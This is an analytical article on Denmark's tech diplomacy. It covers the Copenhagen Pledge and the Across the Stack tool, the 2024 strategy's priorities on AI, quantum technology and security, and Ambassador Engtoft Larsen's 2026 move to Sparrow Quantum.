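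The most tangible product associated with the coalition is the Across the Stack tool, which GNI and BSR published in January 2023. It maps the different kinds of companies in the technology industry and lists human rights questions for each, on the premise that a decision in one part of the industry can do harm elsewhere. For example, a platform may sell user data to a broker, and a government may then buy the data without the legal process it would need to demand it from the platform.

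People consulted on the tool disagreed about its approach, according to the Global Network Initiative (GNI) report *Taking an Ecosystem-wide Approach to Human Rights Due Diligence* (2023). Some thought that looking at companies one by one put all the pressure on those with the most media attention. Others worried that looking at the whole industry would let every company blame someone else. GNI and BSR accepted both points and said each company remained responsible for harms it was involved in.

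Tech for Democracy deserves only part of the credit for the tool. The Dutch foreign ministry paid for it, GNI's working group developed it, and the coalition gave them a place to discuss and refine earlier drafts. A session proposal in the Internet Governance Forum's *Taking an ecosystem approach to emerging HRDD requirements* (2023) gives the coalition more credit, describing the tool as something the partners had developed "under" it.

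The Global Network Initiative's later *Tabletop Compendium* builds on the tool in exercises that teach civil society groups, researchers and companies how businesses respond to government demands. The initiative's *Across The Stack Tool* page suggests uses for investors, regulators and companies but names no company that has changed a product or policy because of the tool. It was still labelled "beta" in 2026.

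### The objection that nobody checks

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought the pledge would do little for democracy because companies did not have to prove that they followed through. In TechTarget's *Tech for democracy gains traction but may pay lip service*, he said visible action mattered more, citing Elon Musk's supply of Starlink internet terminals to Ukraine. Vernon Keenan, another analyst, objected that the pledge does not define its "shared democratic values," so signatories can define them as they like.

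Mueller was largely right about follow-through. Fejerskov and colleagues found only limited efforts to uphold the pledge or monitor signatories, and concluded that its impact was "yet to be seen". The initiative therefore failed to meet one of its original aims. DIPD (2021), a Danish institute that supports political parties abroad, wrote in its invitation to the Days of Action that the aim was to hold governments and companies accountable for their digital responsibility.

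Mueller's alternative also has a weakness. Starlink had an immediate effect, but a donation depends on the donor's goodwill and gives the public no more control over a company than the pledge does.

The reviewers recommended that Denmark publicise the pledge, hold signatories accountable and perhaps organise a global event to review progress. That was feasible, since every signatory had already been asked for its plans in the survey. The ministry could have published the answers and asked each organisation a year later what it had done. This would have worked reasonably well for promises like Microsoft's media literacy campaign, but much less well for GitHub, which mostly described existing policies. It might also have deterred some signatories, though a shorter list of organisations willing to report would probably have been more valuable.

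Holding governments to account would have been harder, because a serious review would have required Danish diplomats to criticise governments they had invited to join. TechTarget pointed out that signatories included Tunisia, which Reporters Without Borders had criticised for blocking the free press.

### What remained by 2026

There is little sign of activity after 2023. The coalition on responsible technology ended that December. In November 2025, the *Tech for Democracy* page of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador still gave the number of signatures as "more than 100", about half the number in the DIIS review. In the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, *Tech for Democracy* (2024) lists the initiative as inactive since 2024, but *The Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy* listed the pledge as active in March 2026. The directory is a weak source and gets the initiative's founding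 year wrong. Most likely, the pledge still exists as a public statement but nobody is doing much to enforce or expand it.

Denmark's next step was the Digital Democracy Initiative, which was still in preparation when Fejerskov and colleagues wrote their review. They expected it to fund civil society organisations and movements, mainly in the Global South. That would help with one problem they had found, since coalition members had often paid for the work themselves and progress depended on who could afford it. But they warned that work on international rules would need separate funding.

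## The 2024 strategy, AI and her departure

The 2021 strategy expired at the end of 2023, and by February 2024 the ministry was preparing a new one. On 8 February, Engtoft Larsen and Rasmussen, the foreign minister, met the Danish parliament's digitalisation committee to discuss tech diplomacy. Parliament published her speaking notes, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tech ambassadørens indledende bemærkninger til det tekniske møde med Folketingets Digitaliseringsudvalg* (2024). In his covering letter, in *DIU alm. del*, Rasmussen (2024) wrote that the spoken word takes precedence, so she may have departed from the notes.

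### Her case to parliament

Engtoft Larsen accepted that technology has always changed societies, and gave the printing press, the telegraph, the atomic bomb and the internet as examples. But she thought the current period differed from earlier industrial revolutions in its speed, its scope and the actors driving it.

She said that Meta, which owns Facebook, had taken almost two decades to reach its global use and influence, while practically every country had needed to take some position on ChatGPT within about a year of its launch. The comparison is uneven, because it sets the time a company took to become powerful against the time governments took to notice a product. The strategy that followed that spring, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World* (2024), has better evidence on speed. According to a chart there, Facebook took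 four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. But Google+, a social network that Google later closed, took only 14 months, so fast adoption doesn't always bring lasting influence.

On scope, she argued that technologies now build on one another. She said larger computers, better algorithms and biotechnology together produce further-reaching breakthroughs than any of them would alone.

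The argument about actors is the strongest justification for having a tech ambassador. She said that public money often drove technological progress fifty years ago, as in President Kennedy's moon programme, and that Denmark invested heavily in wind energy three decades ago. Now the main drivers are enormous companies based outside the EU, which also run much of Europe's critical digital infrastructure. A government can steer a technology fairly directly when it pays for it, but has to legislate or persuade when a foreign company pays.

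She wanted both regulation and diplomatic dialogue. The EU had passed important laws to deal with what she called an enormous asymmetry between large tech companies and countries. She thought dialogue was also needed because the companies were far ahead, had operated for nearly two decades with few if any limits, and held unprecedented power over vital functions of society.

Her notes contain no example of something dialogue can achieve and law cannot. The ministry came closer in the strategy, which described a private business owner deciding whether Ukraine's military would have internet access at the front. The owner is evidently Elon Musk, who had supplied Ukraine with Starlink terminals. The ministry warned that large tech companies might not keep supporting Ukraine if tensions arose. Danish or EU legislation would be little help with a decision like that, so it makes sense to talk to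 the company, although a Danish diplomat has very little leverage there.

### From three priorities to four

The ministry's new priorities were:

- geopolitical engagement with the tech industry, including support for European technology companies;
- responsible governance of new and critical technologies, mainly AI and quantum technology;
- security cooperation on technology with NATO, the EU and the cybersecurity industry;
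- global norms and partnerships, including digital rights and a stronger role for the EU.

In 2021, the priorities had been corporate responsibility, democratic values and human rights, and security. In 2024, the ministry still wanted companies to act more responsibly by protecting privacy and children, countering disinformation, and being more open about their algorithms and the data behind them. But it now combined this demand with the aim of strengthening Europe's own industry in a single priority.

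The ministry wrote that "it is not enough to be those who make the rules". It wanted lower costs and fewer burdens for companies, a larger internal market and more joint European research. The strategy's list of the world's 30 largest tech companies by market value in February 2024 helps explain these aims. Twenty-two of the companies were American and only two, ASML and SAP, came from the EU. Microsoft alone was worth almost five times as much as the two combined.

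One planned activity was a forum where EU governments and leading European tech companies would discuss Europe's position. The strategy no longer mentions the European tech alliance that the ministry had aimed for in 2021.

Quantum technology, which may eventually allow calculations and measurements that today's machines cannot perform, got much more attention than before. Denmark had signed a quantum agreement with the United States in 2022. The government's national quantum strategy gave the foreign ministry an international quantum hub to build partnerships abroad, work on security and attract companies to Denmark. The ministry set up the hub, and V2 Security's conference biography, *Louise Lund Henneberg*, names Henneberg, a career diplomat, as the hub's former team leader.

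The security priority became more specific. The ministry promised cyber dialogues with Britain, Ukraine and the United States, and more involvement in the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international partnership against criminals who lock data and demand payment. It also wanted to work more closely with private cybersecurity companies. These companies are often the first to detect an attack, and the ministry compared their technical insight to that of major intelligence agencies. Better information from them would make it easier to hold attackers accountable.

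Democracy and human rights, previously a separate priority, became one of three parts of the fourth priority. The ministry still promised to be "at the forefront of the fight for human rights and democracy online". It planned to work through the UN Human Rights Council, the Freedom Online Coalition and the Christchurch Call, and defended multi-stakeholder governance of the internet. The strategy listed the Copenhagen Pledge only among past achievements and included no plan to check on its signatories.

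But the Danish government had allocated 300 million kroner, about €40 million, for 2023–2026 to the Digital Democracy Initiative, which supports work such as protecting climate activists and helping civil society groups use AI. This funding is probably a more serious commitment than the pledge, although it does little to change how the large platforms behave.

By 2026, the ministry was presenting its priorities slightly differently for different purposes. Its *Current priorities* summarises all four without using the words "democracy" or "human rights", and describes the fourth as work for a free, open and secure internet. Its longer *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* puts both ideas close to the centre, including the principle that technology rules should be shaped democratically. The ministry therefore still discussed democracy and human rights, but they were no longer the main way it explained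 the policy.

The 2024 strategy also has no KPIs. The 21 targets in the 2021 strategy had weaknesses, but because of them the ministry had to admit some failures. The new strategy lists activities, many phrased as "strengthening" or "supporting" something, and for most of them it would be hard to show that the ministry had failed.

### The plans for AI

The ministry planned to promote Danish priorities and values on AI in multilateral bodies and in talks with leading AI companies. Its stated aim was "understanding and cooperation on norms, rules and standards". The ministry would build on the government's coming AI plans and on recommendations from an expert group on tech giants. It also wanted to strengthen the EU's global influence and publicise Danish uses of AI in areas like health, climate and welfare.

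The strategy's most relevant statement on AI safety is that it is necessary to address "both the short- and long-term systemic risks" of AI. The ministry doesn't define these risks or say which are long-term. The dangers described elsewhere in the strategy are mostly near-term, such as disinformation that AI tailors to individuals, new cybersecurity problems, and the difficulty of telling true from false online. The strategy doesn't discuss people losing control of very capable AI systems, which many safety researchers regard as the central long-term risk. It also names no AI company and proposes no particular safety standard, so it is unclear what Danish diplomats would ask a company like OpenAI to do.

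The ministry made one concrete promise, which was to recruit an AI specialist with deep technical understanding who could explain what the technology meant for foreign and security policy. Such a specialist might have helped a lot, since diplomats who can't assess a company's technical claims have to rely on the company or on outside experts.

It is unclear whether the ministry hired the technical specialist promised in 2024. *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* mentions "tech specialists" on the team but not their fields. In *Tech Advisor for the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador in Silicon Valley*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 14 September 2026, the office sought someone to cover AI, online platforms, data centres and technology regulation. This is a job for a policy analyst rather than a technical specialist, since the required three years of relevant experience could be in foreign policy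 and familiarity with AI was only one of several desirable qualifications.

### Europe, poorer countries and Kurbalija's objection

Engtoft Larsen explained the new priorities to Euronews Next in 2024, a week after the ministry outlined them. She had noticed "increasing tension" between the Global North and South, roughly the world's richer and poorer countries. She said technology should help close the gap, and people should use it "not to hold anyone down, but to lift them up".

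The strategy did contain some practical steps in this direction. The ministry planned partnerships with countries such as Brazil, India and Kenya, and short fellowships in Silicon Valley for people from selected partner countries. The fellowships would let those countries benefit from Denmark's contacts with American companies, a modest but sensible use of the access the office had built up. The ministry also backed EU funding for internet connections and digital infrastructure abroad.

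This is in some tension with the aim of spreading European values through global rules. In a 2022 Ipsos survey included in the strategy, 78% of respondents in China and 71% in India agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% in the United States and 31% in France. Governments whose citizens are this optimistic may care more about getting access to AI than about adopting European safeguards. Engtoft Larsen had told parliament that Denmark wanted equal partnerships with countries outside the West, but those partners might well want different rules.

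Her other main theme in the interview was that Europe should become a "tech superpower". She said that big overseas companies still determined Europe's tech landscape, despite the EU's pioneering regulation. She partly blamed fragmentation, saying that Europe looked like "27 different markets and 27 different jurisdictions", so start-ups moved to the United States to grow. She said she would maintain relations with the American companies, which she described as an effort to keep the Western tech industry "on the right side of history".

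In the same article, Jovan Kurbalija, the DiploFoundation director, objected that negotiating AI rules was the EU's job, not Denmark's. He thought individual countries with political mandates like Denmark's could not set policy directions with Big Tech. He made an exception for cybersecurity, where he said the Lisbon Treaty leaves countries free to make their own laws. That is a little too broad, since the treaty reserves national security to member states but the EU has passed its own cybersecurity laws.

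Kurbalija is mostly right about binding rules, but the ministry had not claimed it could negotiate them alone. It planned to seek a common European position on AI and quantum technology, and wrote that Denmark has the most influence through a strong and well-coordinated EU. Its planned talks with AI companies were meant to complement legislation.

Denmark doesn't need the power to negotiate AI rules to benefit from those talks. Its officials could learn what the companies are building, which would help Denmark argue for better rules in Brussels, and the talks could help with individual problems, as the earlier ones with Google and TikTok had. But Denmark's access was less unusual than it had been in 2017. According to a 2023 DiploFoundation study cited by Euronews Next, 63 countries had some presence in Silicon Valley, including 24 of the 27 EU members. The EU also had its own office there.

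Denmark also pursued its aims at the UN through the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for technology. Engtoft Larsen expected the compact to become the "north star" for tech diplomats. The ministry wanted it to protect human rights, maintain multi-stakeholder governance and help narrow the digital divide. UN members adopted it in September 2024. Denmark's influence on the final text is hard to judge because the country had planned to work mainly through the EU.

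### The EU presidency and reliance on American technology

The ministry had planned to give special priority to European technology companies before and during Denmark's turn in the EU's rotating presidency, in the second half of 2025. The country holding the presidency chairs most meetings of national ministers, so it has some control over what they discuss. But it also has to broker compromises, and only the European Commission can propose most EU laws. The presidency could therefore help Denmark advance Engtoft Larsen's idea of a more unified market, but Denmark could not create that market on its own.

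The work on competitiveness continued afterwards. In *The EU Tech Business Offer* (2026), the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' tech department and the Commission invited companies to an event in Copenhagen on 12 March 2026 about a new EU instrument to help European tech companies expand abroad. This fits the 2024 strategy closely, though an information event does little by itself to create a European competitor to Microsoft or Google.

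The strategy predates Donald Trump's return to the US presidency in January 2025, and much of it assumes a friendly American government. The ministry pointed to the quantum agreement, planned a cyber dialogue with Washington, and supported the EU's trade and technology council with the United States. In her Euronews interview, Engtoft Larsen cited work with the US government on spyware as an example of tech diplomacy.

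Reliance on American technology was already a concern, however. Almost a year before Trump took office again, she had mentioned critical infrastructure controlled by companies outside the EU's jurisdiction in her notes for parliament. By September 2026, this reliance had become an explicit part of the office's work. The person hired through the Silicon Valley advertisement would follow "digital sovereignty and Europe’s technological dependencies", along with hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud computing services. Digital sovereignty usually means a country or region can run its essential digital systems without depending on foreign companies or governments.

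This makes the job in Silicon Valley more awkward, because Danish diplomats there still need good relations with the American companies while also helping Europe understand how to rely on them less.

### The documentary

A documentary about Engtoft Larsen, directed by Susanne Kovács, premiered at the Copenhagen festival CPH:DOX on 13 March 2026. According to the Danish Film Institute's *Techplomacy* (2026), the 93-minute film follows the 33-year-old ambassador from Silicon Valley to the UN as she pushes for regulation, accountability and digital rights. It covers the period from her appointment to the second Trump administration.

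The institute portrays her as having a plan for change but facing immensely powerful forces that write their own rules. This reasonably describes the imbalance between her office and the companies. The institute's phrase "largely unregulated digital world" fits 2020 better than 2026, because by 2026 the EU had introduced its main laws on platforms and their market power.

The institute also warns that under Trump "all progress is at risk of being wiped out". This is too sweeping, because EU laws remain in force whoever is US president, although American pressure could affect how strictly the EU enforces them. The voluntary side of her work is at greater risk. Joint projects with the US government need its cooperation, and companies that made commitments partly to please that government have less reason to keep them if it loses interest.

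### Her move to Sparrow Quantum

Engtoft Larsen left in August 2026, after almost six years. An organisation chart from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) with 5 August in its file name still listed her as head of the tech diplomacy department. A chart marked 21 August (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) listed Henneberg, the former leader of the quantum hub, as acting head. These dates fit Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026), which reported on 7 September that Engtoft Larsen had started as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum three weeks earlier.

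Sparrow Quantum is a Danish company that grew out of research at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. It works on quantum photonics, which uses light to carry information and could become a basis for quantum computers. Engtoft Larsen's reasons for leaving the ministry are unclear, but she was moving into one of the two technologies the 2024 strategy had prioritized.

Soon after taking her new position, she called for more Danish and European investment in quantum technology and warned of foreign takeovers in Computerworld's *Dansk kvante-virksomhed* (3 September 2026). This was consistent with her worry as ambassador about European start-ups moving to the United States. She now also had a commercial interest in the argument, because the headline was about the risk that American buyers would acquire the company if it did not get state support.

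Denmark's first two tech ambassadors both went on to work for technology companies. Klynge joined Microsoft, while Engtoft Larsen joined a much smaller Danish firm in a sector the ministry was openly trying to promote. Her move raises a narrower concern about how the ministry deals with a former department head whose company wants public money. Her former department includes the quantum hub, which is meant to help Danish quantum companies find opportunities abroad.

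The ministry's chart of 21 August listed no permanent successor. IDSF's undated *Speaker Profile* describes Ditte Bjerregaard as acting tech ambassador after two years as deputy. She most likely filled in during Engtoft Larsen's tenure, because the August charts go directly from Engtoft Larsen to Henneberg and the September job advertisement lists a different deputy, Marie Dørup Olesen.
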